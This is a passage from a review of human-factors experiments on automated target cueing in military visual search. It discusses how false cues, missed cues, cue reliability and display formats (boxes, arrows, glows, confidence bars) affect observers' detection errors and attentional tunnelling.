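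In *User acceptance of intelligent avionics* (Becker, Hayes and Gorman, 1991), observers looked at infrared images with symbols over possible targets, rated how useful the system seemed, and then saw where the targets really were. The researchers varied the share of targets that the software marked from 30% to 90%, and the number of false cues per display from 0–1 to 2–8. In the first experiment, according to the 1997 review, no version scored above about 60 out of 100 for tactical value. Only two scored above 50, and both marked at least 70% of targets with no more than one false cue per display. In a second experiment, reducing false cues further did not raise the ratings.

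This is the source of the 70% figure, which is a threshold for what people thought would be useful, not for how well they performed. The same caution applies to *A Human Factors Evaluation of ESAR/ATR Integration for the Theater Missile Defense* (Riegler, Stewart and colleagues, 1998), an evaluation aboard radar surveillance aircraft. Four operators rated the effect of cue boxes on situation awareness at an average of 4.75 out of 5, but the researchers did not score the operators' accuracy.

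Three studies found that much less reliable software could help people identify ships. Participants had to identify a ship in an infrared image as one of seven types, and the software suggested an answer. These results are also taken from the 1997 review. Weisgerber and Savage (1990) found that the software helped people even when it was right only half the time. Kibbe and Weisgerber (1991) limited viewing to between two and eight seconds and found significant gains at 70% and 90% accuracy, but not at 50%. Adams (1991) found gains at both 60% and 90%.

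Software that chooses among seven ship types and is right half the time does far better than chance. If its errors are spread evenly over the other six types, it is six times as likely to suggest "type A" for a type A ship as for a ship of any other type. Software that answered only "target" or "no target" and was right half the time could be worthless. These studies therefore provide little evidence about how many false boxes a person can tolerate in a search.

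Entin, Entin and Serfaty (1996) came closer to that problem, although their targets were black silhouettes on a degraded background. According to See and colleagues, each scene contained seven to ten objects, about half of them targets. The software marked 90% of the targets and either 10% or 40% of the non-targets. People performed better with either version than without cues, and best with the 10% version. In a follow-up, Entin and Entin (1997) found that the version with fewer false cues led to more hits and fewer false alarms. Both versions marked the same share of targets, so frequent false cues seem to have led people to reject some correct cues as well as accept some wrong ones. Decisions took about 25% longer with the software, possibly because people had to call up its supporting information.

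The extra information could also mislead. For each marked object in the 1996 experiment, the software showed the closest match, the closest match with a confidence rating, or the three closest matches. Showing three matches gave the best results when false cues were rare and the worst when they were common.

A single limit is hard to derive from these studies because a false cue meant something different in each. Fulkerson's boxes had predictive values of 50%, 20% and 11%, since each image had one marked target and one, four or eight false cues. The less accurate software in the Entin experiments had a predictive value of about 69%, because half the objects were targets. Three false boxes also give a person much less reason to trust the next box when they appear beside one launcher than when they appear beside ten tanks.

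Even taken at face value, these limits imply little benefit from the boxes in the launcher experiment. The boxes missed a third of the launchers and came with three or four false cues per picture, and Jauer and colleagues had found no gain with three false cues.

### Why easy searches gain least

Adams found that software helped most when it was accurate and the ship image was badly distorted. In *New Alternative Methods of Analyzing Human Behavior in Cued Target Acquisition*, Maltz and Shinar (2003) tested the role of difficulty more directly by varying the complexity of the search and the reliability of the cues. Cues generally improved performance in complex searches but reduced it in easy ones. People relied on the cues more when the search was harder and when they believed the cues were more reliable. Maltz and Shinar concluded that designers should add cues only when a task is hard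 enough to justify the intrusion.

One reason is that a person who does well alone has little to gain from a weaker detector and can do worse by trusting it, as Meyer and Kuchar's model predicts. Boxes also take time to check. In the launcher experiment, correct answers at the open site took an average of 3.2 seconds without boxes and 4.3 seconds with them.

The accuracy figures from that experiment also seem to fit Maltz and Shinar's result, but they support it only weakly. When all three vehicles had boxes, observers scored nine points below the unaided average at the open site, but 16 points above it at the treeline and 19 points above it at the sparse site. These comparisons have the same flaw as the one for false boxes, because they compare each set of marked pictures with the unaided average for the whole site.

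A more recent experiment, *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (2025), measured how efficiently people processed information when a cue was added. Correct cues did not detectably reduce efficiency, but wrong cues did, and a more reliable aid improved efficiency overall. Efficiency did not differ detectably between the easier and harder versions of the task. This does not directly contradict the earlier findings of an effect of difficulty, because a cue can slow people down without changing what they find, and the two levels of difficulty may have been too similar to matter.

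Reserving cues for hard searches has a practical drawback, because those searches are often hard for the software too. This problem did not show up in the launcher experiment because the researchers chose 20 pictures of each box pattern at each site, which fixed the detector's hit rate at 67% everywhere. Observers therefore faced the same proportion of cue misses among the pines as in the open field, however the detector would have performed on unselected pictures.

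### A neural network and people with weapons

Deza, Surana and Eckstein used a more modern detector in *Assessment of Faster R-CNN in Man-Machine collaborative search*. They had 120 observers search computer-generated outdoor scenes for people carrying weapons. Each scene had 20 people, zero to three of them armed. Observers reported how many armed people they saw and then clicked on where those people had been. The detector put red boxes on people it classified as armed and blue boxes on people it classified as unarmed.

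Each observer completed two 20-minute sessions. One group of 30 had the detector only in the second session, another had it only in the first, a third had it in both and the fourth never had it. This design let the researchers separate the effect of the boxes from the effect of practice. They classed observers as stronger if they had found a larger share of targets than the detector in their first session, and as weaker otherwise. They analysed the scenes with the smallest people.

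Both groups made fewer false alarms with the detector. The pooled d' scores also went up:

| | d' without the detector | d' with the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger observers | 2.84 | 3.13 |
| Weaker observers | 2.42 | 2.62 |
| Detector alone | 2.78 | n/a |

However, when the researchers compared the second sessions of groups with and without the detector, they found no statistically significant change in d'. The evidence that the detector reduced false alarms is therefore stronger than the evidence that it helped participants tell armed people from unarmed ones.

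The weaker observers scored below the detector even when they were using it, so on this measure they would have done better to copy it. The stronger observers scored above the detector, but well below what the two could achieve together. Meyer and Kuchar's approximation gives an upper limit of about 3.7 for the stronger group and 3.4 for the weaker one, if the person's errors and the detector's were independent. They probably weren't, since both were judging the same tiny figures, and the formula also assumes the best possible detector threshold. But shared errors cannot explain why the weaker group scored below the detector itself.

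Part of the reason may be that weaker observers used some of the detector's help to work faster. The researchers had asked observers to complete as many scenes as they could as well as to be accurate. Weaker observers spent less time on each scene when they had the detector and completed more scenes as a result. With the detector, they looked at each scene for about nine seconds on average, compared with 14 for the stronger group. An experiment with a fixed viewing time could test this explanation.

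Eye tracking showed that the boxes got observers to a target sooner. Observers with the detector were usually looking at a target by their third fixation (the third point where their eyes came to rest). But the boxes did not significantly reduce the share of targets that observers never looked at. The boxes may have helped weaker observers make fewer mistakes about the armed people they did look at, but this effect fell just short of statistical significance.

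Every box in this experiment was on a person, so false cues could mark unarmed people as armed but could not fall on background such as trees. In the launcher experiment, most of the boxes were on background. People can often reject a box on a tree at a glance, but they may make the same error as the software about a person holding something long and thin. Most target cues leave non-targets unmarked, whereas here a blue box could label an armed person as unarmed. Deza and colleagues don't report separately how often observers overlooked armed people in blue boxes, so we can't tell how many omissions the detector caused.

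### Real errors or invented ones

In *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making* (2024), researchers at Sandia National Laboratories asked people to find a letter T among Ls and showed them invented boxes that supposedly came from a machine-learning model. Participants found more targets with the boxes than those in a separate experiment did without them, even when the boxes were right only half the time. As with the ship labels, a cue that is right half the time is useful when there are many possible answers, because a person who checks the box first will often find the T straight away and can still search the rest of the display if it isn't there.

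Invented cues solve the main problem with the launcher experiment, because a researcher can put a correct box on a picture for one group and a false box on the same picture for another, so that any difference in accuracy comes from the box. But the invented errors may look nothing like a real detector's. A false box placed at random will often be on something nobody would mistake for a target, and an invented cue miss is as likely to leave an obvious tank unmarked as a hidden one. Such an experiment could therefore underestimate how often people accept a real detector's false cues and overestimate how often they catch its cue misses.

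### Pictures that stand still

Pilots and gunners rarely search one picture at their own pace. Turner (1995), in *Quantifying Human Performance of a Dynamic Military Target Detection Task*, noted that laboratory images usually contain one target or none, while a pilot watches moving terrain that may contain several and has little time to strike them. One infrared targeting system had a view 1.67 degrees wide, which aircrews compared to looking through a soda straw.

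Calculating a false-alarm rate requires counting the places without a target, which nobody can do in a moving scene. Evaluators of target recognition software therefore plotted the share of targets found against the number of false alarms. Turner adapted this method for people and tested it on 12 observers watching infrared footage of low-level flights. The method's results closely tracked a version of d'. The observers had no cues, because Turner wanted an unaided baseline for judging the software.

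They were worse at detecting targets at long range, especially in humid air. A target overlooked at long range in a still-image experiment counts as a miss, but in flight the pilot may find it a few seconds later as the aircraft gets closer. How serious the omission is then depends on whether there is still time to act.

Time matters for false cues too. Observers in the launcher experiment could spend 14.5 seconds finding a launcher among pines after rejecting four wrong boxes and still be scored as correct, but a pilot with five seconds would have missed it. Kibbe and Weisgerber found that time limits made no difference to accuracy, but their observers only had to name a ship already in front of them, so a false label could not send them to the wrong part of the picture.

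## Virtual-scene searches: uncued targets that go unseen

Even a correct cue can draw people away from something more important elsewhere in a scene. This is hard to study with small pictures because people can see most of the scene at once. In *Effects of Frame of Reference and Viewing Condition on Attentional Issues*, Yeh, Wickens and Seagull (1998) instead surrounded people with virtual terrain containing a hidden nuclear device that the cues never marked.

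### A nuclear device beside a tank

The 16 participants were eight Army personnel and eight civilians from the University of Illinois. Each sat in a room ten feet square with still images of hilly terrain on three walls. They wore glasses that simulated a helmet-mounted display by adding green symbols to the middle of their view. They had to find an object, identify it as friendly or hostile if it was a tank or a soldier, and give its compass bearing. While searching, they watched a bar on the display and pressed a button whenever it passed a marker.

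Tanks, soldiers and land mines each appeared on 30% of trials. On the remaining 10%, a nuclear device appeared together with a tank or a soldier. The cue was an arrow that pointed towards the target and turned into a lock-on symbol once the target was in view. Every tank and half the mines had a cue, but soldiers and nuclear devices never did. There were no false cues.

The researchers tried to make the device easy to find. They told participants that reporting it took priority over the other targets, and they gave it more contrast with the background. They also put it within 15 degrees of the tank or soldier, where it would probably come into view as someone turned towards that target.

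Participants found about 98% of the tanks and soldiers on ordinary trials. They found the device on 72% of trials when it was beside an uncued soldier, but on only 53% when it was beside a cued tank. Mines, which were expected targets, appeared both with and without cues. Participants found the cued mines much faster but not significantly more often, since they eventually found nearly all of the uncued ones too.

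An ideal observer would have had no reason to miss more devices beside tanks than beside soldiers. It would need more evidence in unmarked areas only for targets the software is supposed to mark, and these cues never marked nuclear devices. If the researchers paired devices equally often with tanks and soldiers, devices were also equally common on trials with and without an arrow. The device looked the same on both kinds of trial, and participants always had three kinds of object to look for: a tank, mine or device with an arrow, and a soldier, mine or device without one.

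Yeh and colleagues called this effect cognitive tunnelling, also known as attentional tunnelling. *Enhancing Visual Search Performance* (Warden, 2024) adds a condition taken from Wickens, that attention must stay on one thing for longer than is optimal. A person who turns to the tank first is using the arrow as intended, but is tunnelling if they then report the tank without checking for a more important object 15 degrees away.

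One weakness is that the two kinds of trial differed in the target as well as the cue. Tanks and soldiers look different, and people might find tanks sooner even without an arrow. Yeh and colleagues avoided comparing the two for this reason and used mines to measure the benefit of cueing, but they never put a nuclear device beside a mine. Comparing detection of the device beside cued and uncued mines would have removed the problem.

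### Narrowed attention, or a search that ended too soon?

Participants could report only one object per trial, and the walls went dark once they did. Anyone who reported the tank before noticing the device could no longer find it. The arrow led people to the tank quickly, so they may have missed more devices simply because they spent less time searching.

A rough calculation shows that search time alone could explain the whole difference. Suppose that, until people find the tank or soldier, they have the same chance of noticing the device in each second of the search. Then, without any narrowing of attention, both the 53% and the 72% would result if soldiers took about 1.7 times as long to find as cued tanks. Search times in the experiment ranged from about 5 to 15 seconds, so a difference of that size is quite possible.

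The response times fit this explanation, but they don't prove it. Participants who found the device found it sooner beside a tank than beside a soldier. We would expect this if people report whichever object they notice first, because when the device takes a long time to notice, they will usually notice and report the cued tank instead. But the arrow also turned people's heads towards the device, which would have made it quicker to find.

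Participants sometimes failed to notice targets that passed through their field of view. A person who missed the device may have looked straight at it without recognising it, or may never have looked at it. Eye-movement data might have helped to show which had happened, but the researchers recorded only head direction.

On either explanation, the cue probably caused some of the omissions. Participants knew that the device took priority, so they had good reason to look around before reporting a tank. Which explanation is correct matters more outside the laboratory, where a soldier who reports a tank can still go on to find the device. A rule that soldiers must keep searching after the first target might help those who stop too early, but it would do less for those whose attention stays on the tank.

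Yeh and colleagues thought that the form of the display also mattered. Some participants saw symbols that stayed attached to the landscape as they turned their heads, and others saw symbols fixed in place on the display. The first group found more of the devices, but the difference was statistically significant only for devices beside uncued soldiers, where there was no cue to hold anyone's attention. The result is therefore weak evidence that attaching symbols to the landscape reduces tunnelling. *Target cuing in visual search* (Yeh, Wickens and Seagull, 1999), the team's journal article, covers two experiments on the same question.

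### When people can report both targets

In Warden's experiments, people could report two targets in the same scene. In the first experiment, participants sat in front of a 49-inch monitor that filled 128 degrees of their view. They studied a picture of an everyday object, such as a rock or a can, then searched for it among 12 to 37 objects in an outdoor scene. On about one trial in six, the scene also contained an explosive device, such as a landmine or a pipe bomb. Participants knew that the explosive took priority and that the cues would mark only the everyday objects. Each trial continued until the participant pressed a key.

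Cues reduced errors on the everyday objects from 13.5% to 4.5% and average search time from 5.0 to 3.2 seconds. Participants missed 47.7% of the explosives when the everyday object had a cue and 43.5% when it didn't. The difference was in the direction that tunnelling predicts, but it was not statistically significant.

The experiment could easily have missed a real effect, because each participant saw only two scenes with an uncued explosive. The evidence for an effect was strongest with the most effective cue, a line from the centre of the screen to the target. Participants missed about 11 percentage points more explosives with this cue than without a cue, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −1 to 23 points. That range includes both no effect and the 19-point difference in the nuclear device experiment.

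The second experiment used an augmented-reality headset whose display covered only 43 degrees of a 157-degree scene, so people had to turn their heads to search. The 33 participants analysed missed about 65% of the explosives. They again tended to miss more explosives when the everyday object had a cue, but the difference was not significant. Warden's third experiment was a simulated walk in virtual reality. Warden describes tunnelling across the dissertation as only a trend.

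The smaller difference suggests that the one-report rule may have produced part of the original effect. However, Yeh and colleagues also made their nuclear device stand out, whereas Warden reduced the contrast of all the objects so that none would. Even when allowed to continue, some people may have found the everyday object, pressed the key and moved on, a form of early quitting that also occurs in medical searches.

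Some of Warden's conditions combined two cues, such as an arrow showing the general direction and a highlight around the object itself. Compared with single cues, double cues in the headset reduced search time from 5.2 to 4.0 seconds and errors from 8.8% to 6.4%. They did not detectably increase the number of missed explosives in either experiment. More help with the routine target therefore doesn't always noticeably increase tunnelling, although each condition had so few explosives that a modest increase could have gone undetected.

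False cues had a much clearer effect. In half of the trials, the cues marked the wrong object one time in six. When they did, participants failed to select the right object 25% of the time on the desktop monitor and 51% of the time in the headset, compared with 13% and 25% without cues. Warden attributes these errors to people following the cue without checking it, but search times suggest that many did check. In the headset, they averaged 7.0 seconds with a false cue and 4.4 seconds with a correct one. The real target was far from the false cue and usually outside the display, so someone who doubted the cue still faced a long search.

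Double cues didn't significantly increase these errors either. By contrast, an earlier paper, *Fast, Accurate, But Sometimes Too-Compelling Support* (Warden, Wickens and colleagues, 2023), compared an arrow, a minimap and an icon and found that the most helpful cue did the most harm when it was wrong.

### Why a better cue can make each miss costlier

Warden combined the results for perfect and imperfect cues when analysing the explosives, so those results can't show whether tunnelling depends on reliability. Yeh and Wickens (2001) tested this directly in *Display signaling in augmented reality*. Sixteen military personnel flew a simulated drone over terrain and searched for camouflaged targets, with cues that were 100% or 75% reliable (apparently the share of cues that were correct). Cues again helped people find expected targets and drew attention away from unexpected ones. Both effects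 were smaller with the less reliable cues.

*Attention and Trust Biases in the Design of Augmented Reality Displays* (Yeh, 2000) reports the same pattern. People found more of the unexpected targets beside a cued object when the cues were only partly reliable, probably because an unreliable cue gives people a reason to keep looking around. But unreliable cues don't make people sceptical enough to avoid errors of commission. According to Warden, participants in the 2001 study accepted incorrectly cued objects 40% of the time.

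The researchers also varied how realistic the terrain looked. *Effects of Cue Reliability, Realism, and Interactivity on Biases of Attention* (Yeh and Wickens, 2000), a conference paper on what appears to be the same experiment, reports that half of the 16 participants also steered through the terrain themselves. The 2001 article found that more realistic imagery made people rely more on reliable cues. Yeh's dissertation found no direct effect of realism on trust and attributes the effects of realism to targets being harder to see. If that is right, people relied more on the cues because the search was harder, as Maltz and Shinar found, and not because the imagery was more convincing.

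If people search less carefully when cues are more reliable, they are more likely to miss each target that the software fails to mark. The total number of omissions can still fall, because there are fewer such targets. For example, suppose software marks 75 of 100 tanks, and a crew used to its failures finds 60% of the other 25. The crew overlooks ten tanks. Better software marks 95 tanks, but the crew trusts it more and finds only 40% of the other five. The crew then overlooks 60% of the unmarked tanks instead of 40%, but this amounts to three tanks instead of ten.

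The calculation changes when the software can't recognise some of the targets. Suppose the same ground also contains 20 missile launchers of a type missing from the software's training data, and the crew finds them at the same rate as unmarked tanks. The crew misses 8 launchers with the old software and 12 with the better software. Although the better software outperforms the old one at every task it was built for, the crew does slightly worse overall with it if missing a launcher is twice as bad as missing a tank.

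The nuclear device and the explosives were targets that no cue ever marked. A crew can reasonably be more confident that unmarked ground contains no tanks, but not that it contains no launchers. To avoid this mistake, a crew needs to know which kinds of target the software covers as well as how often it is right.

### How reliable a cue has to be before it helps

Monfort, Graybeal and colleagues (2018), in *Reliability requirements for augmented reality in visual search tasks*, investigated how reliable cues must be to be better than no cues. Their 140 participants, a mix of students and online workers, clicked on every tank they could find in computer-generated grassland, with no time limit. The cues were tank icons. One group had miss-prone cues, which left some tanks unmarked, and the other had false-alarm-prone cues, which also marked some houses. After nine scenes without cues, each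 person worked with six cueing systems between 25% and 100% reliable.

Miss-prone cues never made people miss more tanks than they had missed unaided, even when only a quarter of the tanks had an icon. False-alarm-prone cues made people miss more tanks than they had unaided with only a fairly small share of errors. Overall, people with false-alarm-prone cues were more than four times as likely to miss a tank as people with miss-prone cues. The harm was greatest for distant tanks, where people were less able to check a cue themselves. Monfort and colleagues concluded that no single level of reliability guarantees a benefit.

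Their two groups faced different tasks, however, because "reliability" had a different meaning in each. Every system came with nine scenes containing 36 marked or unmarked objects that counted towards its reliability:

| Reliability | Miss-prone cues: tanks with an icon | Miss-prone cues: tanks without an icon | False-alarm-prone cues: tanks with an icon | False-alarm-prone cues: houses with an icon |
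|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 9 | 27 | 9 | 27 |
| 55% | 20 | 16 | 20 | 16 |
| 85% | 30 | 6 | 30 | 6 |
| 100% | 36 | 0 | 36 | 0 |

With miss-prone cues, there were always 36 tanks, and every icon marked a tank. With false-alarm-prone cues, every tank had an icon, but there were fewer tanks when reliability was lower. All the tanks this second group missed were therefore marked, so people missed them by overlooking or rejecting correct cues, as in Entin and Entin's experiment, rather than by failing to search unmarked ground.

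The falling number of tanks makes some of the results hard to interpret. People may have missed more tanks partly because tanks were rarer, not only because of the false cues. They also spent less time on each scene as false cues became more common, which Monfort and colleagues interpret as giving up. But a scene with fewer tanks needs fewer clicks, so it should take less time even if people don't give up.

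The measure of false alarms has a similar problem, because it was the share of clicks that landed on something other than a tank. If someone always clicked on 90% of marked tanks and 10% of marked houses, about 2% of their clicks would be wrong at 85% reliability and 25% at 25% reliability, even though they treated the cues the same way. The rise in false alarms is therefore not good evidence that frequent false cues made people more willing to accept them.

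The results for miss-prone cues are easier to interpret. Participants searched for longer as more tanks went unmarked, and they reported more mental effort. They knew that unmarked tanks were common, had no time limit and could click on as many objects as they liked, so the task did little to encourage tunnelling. Practice may have helped too, because the unaided scenes always came first.

This part of the experiment can't show how people deal with rare cue misses. At 85% reliability, only 6 of the 36 tanks had no cue icon, and the analysis counted cued and uncued tanks together. If the cues made someone overlook two more of those six but find two more of the other 30, the total number found would stay the same.

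Participants' trust fell by similar amounts with both kinds of cue, although their performance differed greatly. Monfort and colleagues point out that some sensors in development would let soldiers adjust the detection threshold. A soldier worried about missing a target would be tempted to lower the threshold and accept more false cues, and might not notice if this made them miss more targets.

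## Augmented-reality experiments: how the form of the cue changes the errors

Developers can also change how a cue is displayed without changing the detection threshold. A headset or tablet can show the same detection as an arrow, a spot on a map, a box, a glow or a picture of the suspected target. The soldier has to do much more checking with some of these forms than with others.

### An arrow or a picture

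Warden and colleagues compared three forms of cue in a real room. Wearing headsets, 56 students sat facing 48 objects built from toy bricks, spread over a 180-degree arc on the floor, a table and a shelf. Before each search, the headset showed a picture of one object for five seconds. The students then had to find that object, look at it and press a button. One block of trials had no cue, and each of the others had a different one: an arrow that kept pointing at one object as the students turned their heads, a map of the room with one object outlined, or the picture, kept in view during the search.

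The cues were always right for half the students, but for the other half they were wrong on two of the 12 trials with each form of cue. On those trials, the object the student had studied was not in the room, and the arrow or map marked a look-alike that differed from it in two respects, such as colour and shape. The correct response was to select a plain blue object, which meant "not here".

| | Arrow | Map | Picture |
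|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when the cue was right | 89% | n/a | 80% |
| Accuracy when the cue was wrong | 13% | about the same as the arrow | 43% |
| Seconds taken by students who were fooled | 11 | 15 | 38 |
| Seconds taken by students who were not | 41 | 38 | 52 |

(One sentence in the article gives 57% instead of 43% for the picture, but the article's other figures fit 43%.)

The arrow improved accuracy the most when it was right, but it also reduced accuracy the most when it was wrong. Every form still raised average accuracy above the 65% that students achieved without a cue, because most cues were right. With one cue in six wrong, the figures in the table average about 76% for the arrow and 74% for the picture. If people kept responding the same way, the picture would give higher average accuracy than the arrow once more than about 23% of cues were wrong.

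Warden and colleagues explain the search times with a simple model. Someone without a cue looks at one object after another and, on average, finds the target halfway through:

search time = a + nT/2

Here n is the number of objects, T is the time needed to look at one and reject it, and a is the time needed to confirm the target and respond. The cues change the equation:

- arrow: a + T
- map: a + T + the time needed to work out where a point on the map is in the room
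- picture: a′ + (n − x)T/2

In the last equation, x is the number of objects the person can rule out at a glance, perhaps because they are red and the picture shows something green. The term a′ is a longer confirmation time.

The researchers estimate T at about 0.4 seconds, so the arrow should save about nine seconds with 48 objects, and it saved about ten. The picture should have saved some time too, but students were slower with it than without any cue. They may have inspected each object more carefully, because the instructions told them to make sure it matched. In *Visual Search in Augmented Reality*, an earlier experiment with 32 objects and cues that were always right, Warden, Wickens and colleagues measured search times of 9.2 seconds with the picture, 10.2 without a cue and 4.9 with the arrow.

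The model also helps explain the errors of commission. A picture gives no location, so a person can use it only by comparing it with the objects in the room. An arrow leaves only one comparison to make, and a person can skip it and still press the button. Students who did check the object under the arrow had to compare it with their memory of some coloured bricks, whereas those with the picture could look back and forth between the picture and the object.

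Poor memory may have contributed to the errors as much as skipped checks. Students who always followed the arrow would have been right on every trial where the arrow was right, but these students were right on only 89% of those trials. They also accepted wrong arrows about 87% of the time, so any checking they did barely distinguished right arrows from wrong ones. If every mistake on trials with a wrong cue was a choice of the look-alike, sensitivity (d') was about 0.1 with the arrow and 0.7 with the picture. The picture therefore seems to have made people both more cautious and better at telling the target from the look-alike.

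Rejecting a wrong arrow was also slow, taking students 41 seconds, and a soldier under fire may not have that long. A person has to look at everything to conclude that an object is missing, so the model's search time is nT instead of nT/2.

### Why the arrow's failure rate is probably too high

The trials with incorrect cues put the arrow at a greater disadvantage than the picture. In these trials, the arrow pointed at the wrong object, while the picture still showed the object the student had studied and was misleading only because that object was no longer in the room. A fairer comparison would have shown a picture of the look-alike instead.

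The article also doesn't report how often students chose the look-alike without a cue. The researchers made eight look-alikes, two for each condition, which suggests that the target was sometimes missing on unaided trials too. Warden and colleagues instead use the error rate for all unaided trials, which they put at about 30%, to estimate that automation bias caused about half the errors with the picture and most of those with the arrow. But the target was present on most unaided trials, and people may choose a look-alike more often when they can't compare it with the real object.

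Each form of cue was wrong on only 56 trials (two for each of 28 students), so the arrow's 13% represents about seven correct responses. The gap between the arrow and the picture is still too large to be due to chance. But students got no feedback, so they had little opportunity to learn what the cue's mistakes looked like.

False cues led to fewer errors in Warden's later experiments (25% at a desktop monitor and 51% in a headset), where the real target was still in the scene. The tasks differed in other ways too, but whether people accept a false cue seems to depend heavily on what it marks and whether they can find a better match. The 87% is best read as an estimate of the error rate when a false cue marks a near-perfect decoy and no real target is present. It covers only errors of commission, because the software never left a target in the room unmarked.

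### On the helmet or in the hand

A headset lets soldiers see symbols without looking down at a screen, but it puts those symbols in front of the scene they are searching. Yeh, Merlo and colleagues compared these effects in two experiments, reported in *Head Up versus Head Down* (2003). Participants looked for hidden targets while monitoring a second task on either a helmet-mounted or a handheld display. The cues varied in how precisely they marked a target's position.

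When the helmet display showed little besides the cues, people detected cued targets better with it than with the handheld display, even if the cues were imprecise. The helmet gave no advantage for targets without a cue. When it also showed irrelevant information, people detected targets less well than with the handheld display, and the disadvantage grew with the amount of data they had to inspect. Clutter can therefore cause people to miss targets even when the detector makes no mistake.

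Warden and colleagues describe an experiment from the same research group in which soldiers received cues that were 85% reliable. An arrow on the helmet display helped more than a handheld display when it was right, but hurt performance more when it marked a non-target. Warden's review of this work adds that more immersive displays drew more attention away from important uncued targets. The helmet display therefore seems to make detection faster and better when the software is right, but to increase errors of both commission and omission when it is wrong.

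### When the mark is a few degrees off

Software can recognise a target correctly and still draw the mark in the wrong place, for example because the headset is badly calibrated. Graybeal, Gerrity and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of such misplaced marks in *Spatial Accuracy Requirements for Visual Search Cues*. They analysed data from 29 soldiers who used realistic hand grips to rotate a simulated infrared sensor, shown on a desktop screen. In each scene, the soldiers had 60 seconds to find the one person holding a rifle among people standing in a 60-degree arc.

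A symbol marked the gunman's position exactly or was off by one, three or five degrees. The researchers also varied the range and the spacing between people, from half a metre to 20 metres. At the close range, soldiers could easily see the target without zooming in, and even a five-degree error made little difference. At the longest range, they could detect the target only with the zoom:

| Cue at the longest range | Targets found | Average time saved compared with no cue |
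|---|---|---|
| Exact | 99.3% | 21.2 seconds |
| 1 degree off | 98.6% | 18.1 seconds |
| 3 degrees off | 94.9% | 13.4 seconds |
| 5 degrees off | 94.5% | 12.9 seconds |
| None | 70.6% | n/a |

In the densest crowd at that range, soldiers without a cue found only 39% of the targets. The sensor's eight-degree view contained about 279 people, so a mark five degrees off was roughly 170 people away from the gunman. The mark still helped, because soldiers could search the area around it instead of the whole arc.

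Inaccurate marks mostly slowed the soldiers down. Of 127 failures in about 4,350 trials, 105 occurred because the soldier ran out of time, and the other 22 because the soldier designated the wrong place. With less time to search, more of the delays would presumably have become omissions.

The low number of wrong designations is weaker evidence about errors of commission than it seems. Graybeal and colleagues counted a response as correct if it was within 1.35 degrees of the gunman, so a soldier who simply accepted the bystander beneath a mark that was one degree off would have scored a hit. Such mistakes would have shown up with the larger offsets, and they were rare. But nobody else in the scene held anything that looked like a rifle, so soldiers could reject a bystander after one zoomed-in look, an easy check that Warden's students didn't have.

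The soldiers could also count on finding exactly one gunman, never more than five degrees from the cue. The experiment had no cues in empty areas and no unmarked targets in the cued scenes. The experiment supports using a rough cue to narrow a search, provided that the person knows it is rough and can recognise the target. An exact-looking arrow over the wrong person doesn't show that the cue is rough. A shaded area as wide as the likely error might, although Graybeal and colleagues didn't test one. Warden cites earlier attention research that similarly found that small, precise cues work best when they are reliable and broader ones when they are not.

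### A box or a glow at a checkpoint

Boxes are designed to be conspicuous, so a subtler mark might leave more attention for the rest of the scene. The US Army Soldier Center tested this in *Aided target recognition visual design impacts on cognition in simulated augmented reality*, which analysed data from 40 soldiers guarding a checkpoint in virtual reality. On each trial, a simulated soldier in camouflage walked towards the participants among civilians, and they had to decide from his camouflage pattern whether he was a friend or an enemy. Some patterns were clearly friendly or enemy, and others were blends of the two.

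Each participant completed one block with yellow boxes, one with a soft yellow glow around the figures and one with no marks. In the two aided blocks, the software always marked the approaching soldier and also marked each civilian with a probability of one in three. Three or four of the civilians in view usually had a mark, so less than a quarter of the visible marks were on the soldier.

The cue's format had little effect on errors, and neither boxes nor the glow detectably changed the overall error rate. Participants misclassified about 7% of soldiers with the clearest patterns and 50% of those with the most ambiguous ones. The marks also didn't help participants spot the soldier sooner, probably because he could appear in only four places. Participants let him come about two metres closer before deciding with boxes than with the glow or no marks.

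Participants were more frustrated with the glow than without marks, with average ratings of about 45 and 36 out of 100. The box's average of 38 did not differ reliably from either. Several participants said the glow made their eyes uncomfortable. The researchers had given it a grainy texture to imitate the limited resolution of current headsets, which may have made it flicker as the soldier moved. The complaints may apply only to this glow and not to soft highlighting in general. According to the Soldier Center study, Kneusel and Mozer (2017) had consistently found soft highlights better than hard-edged ones in visual search, but most work on such cues used still images.

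The checkpoint task could not show whether boxes or glows lead to more omissions of the main target, because the approaching soldier always had a mark in the aided blocks and participants never had to find one that the software had missed. It was also a poor test of commission, because participants knew that the civilians' marks were false, and their trigger buttons were for classifying the soldier as friendly or enemy. The study counted mistakes about camouflage, which neither mark gave any information about. The similar error rates are therefore no evidence that boxes and glows would be equally safe in a search.

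The study did include one item that was never marked, a civilian in a window whom participants had to report. They reported 87.5% of these civilians, with no overall difference between formats. But the civilian appeared on about 80% of trials, so people expected one, whereas the nuclear device that people often overlooked beside a cued tank was rare.

The glow might be worse for attention, though the researchers treat the evidence as tentative. Half the civilians were programmed to appear only while the participant was looking at the approaching soldier. In the glow block, participants reported 81% of these civilians and 90% of the others. This result does not support the idea that a softer mark frees attention for the surroundings.

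### Showing how sure the software is

The glow in the checkpoint study looked the same on the soldier as on a wrongly marked civilian. A graded mark would be stronger where the software is more confident. In the earlier example of four scored objects, a threshold of 0.70 left the tank under trees (0.45) unmarked. A graded system could give the tank a faint mark, which might prevent an omission. But the burnt-out wreck (0.60) would get a stronger mark, so the person would still have to examine both.

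Gardony, Whitig and Okano (2024), in *Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information in Augmented Reality Aided Target Recognition*, added a confidence display to the checkpoint task. They analysed data from 29 soldiers, who saw a box alone, a box with a horizontal bar above it, or a box with a row of ten dots. The bar or dots filled up as the software's estimate moved from "friendly" to "enemy". They updated ten times a second and fluctuated to show uncertainty, becoming steadier and more accurate as the figure approached. Boxes that wrongly marked civilians had no bar or dots.

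The researchers expected the displays to improve accuracy, with the dots working best because people often understand "8 out of 10" more easily than a percentage. They found little evidence that either display changed the overall error rate, but the displays seemed to change the kind of error soldiers made with distant figures in the clearest camouflage. With the box alone, 18% of soldiers' "enemy" answers and 38% of their "friendly" answers were wrong. With the bar, both error rates were 39%. With the dots, they were 33% and 37%.

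The experiment used equal numbers of friendly and enemy figures, so we can convert these percentages into rough error rates:

| Display | Enemies called friendly | Friendly soldiers called enemy |
|---|---|---|
| Box alone | about 55% | about 10% |
| Box and bar | about 39% | about 39% |
| Box and dots | about 42% | about 29% |

The confidence displays seem to have reduced one error and increased the other. These estimates are imprecise, with wide statistical ranges, because each soldier saw only about four such figures per block. For one of the bar's results, the published range doesn't include the estimate, presumably because of a misprint.

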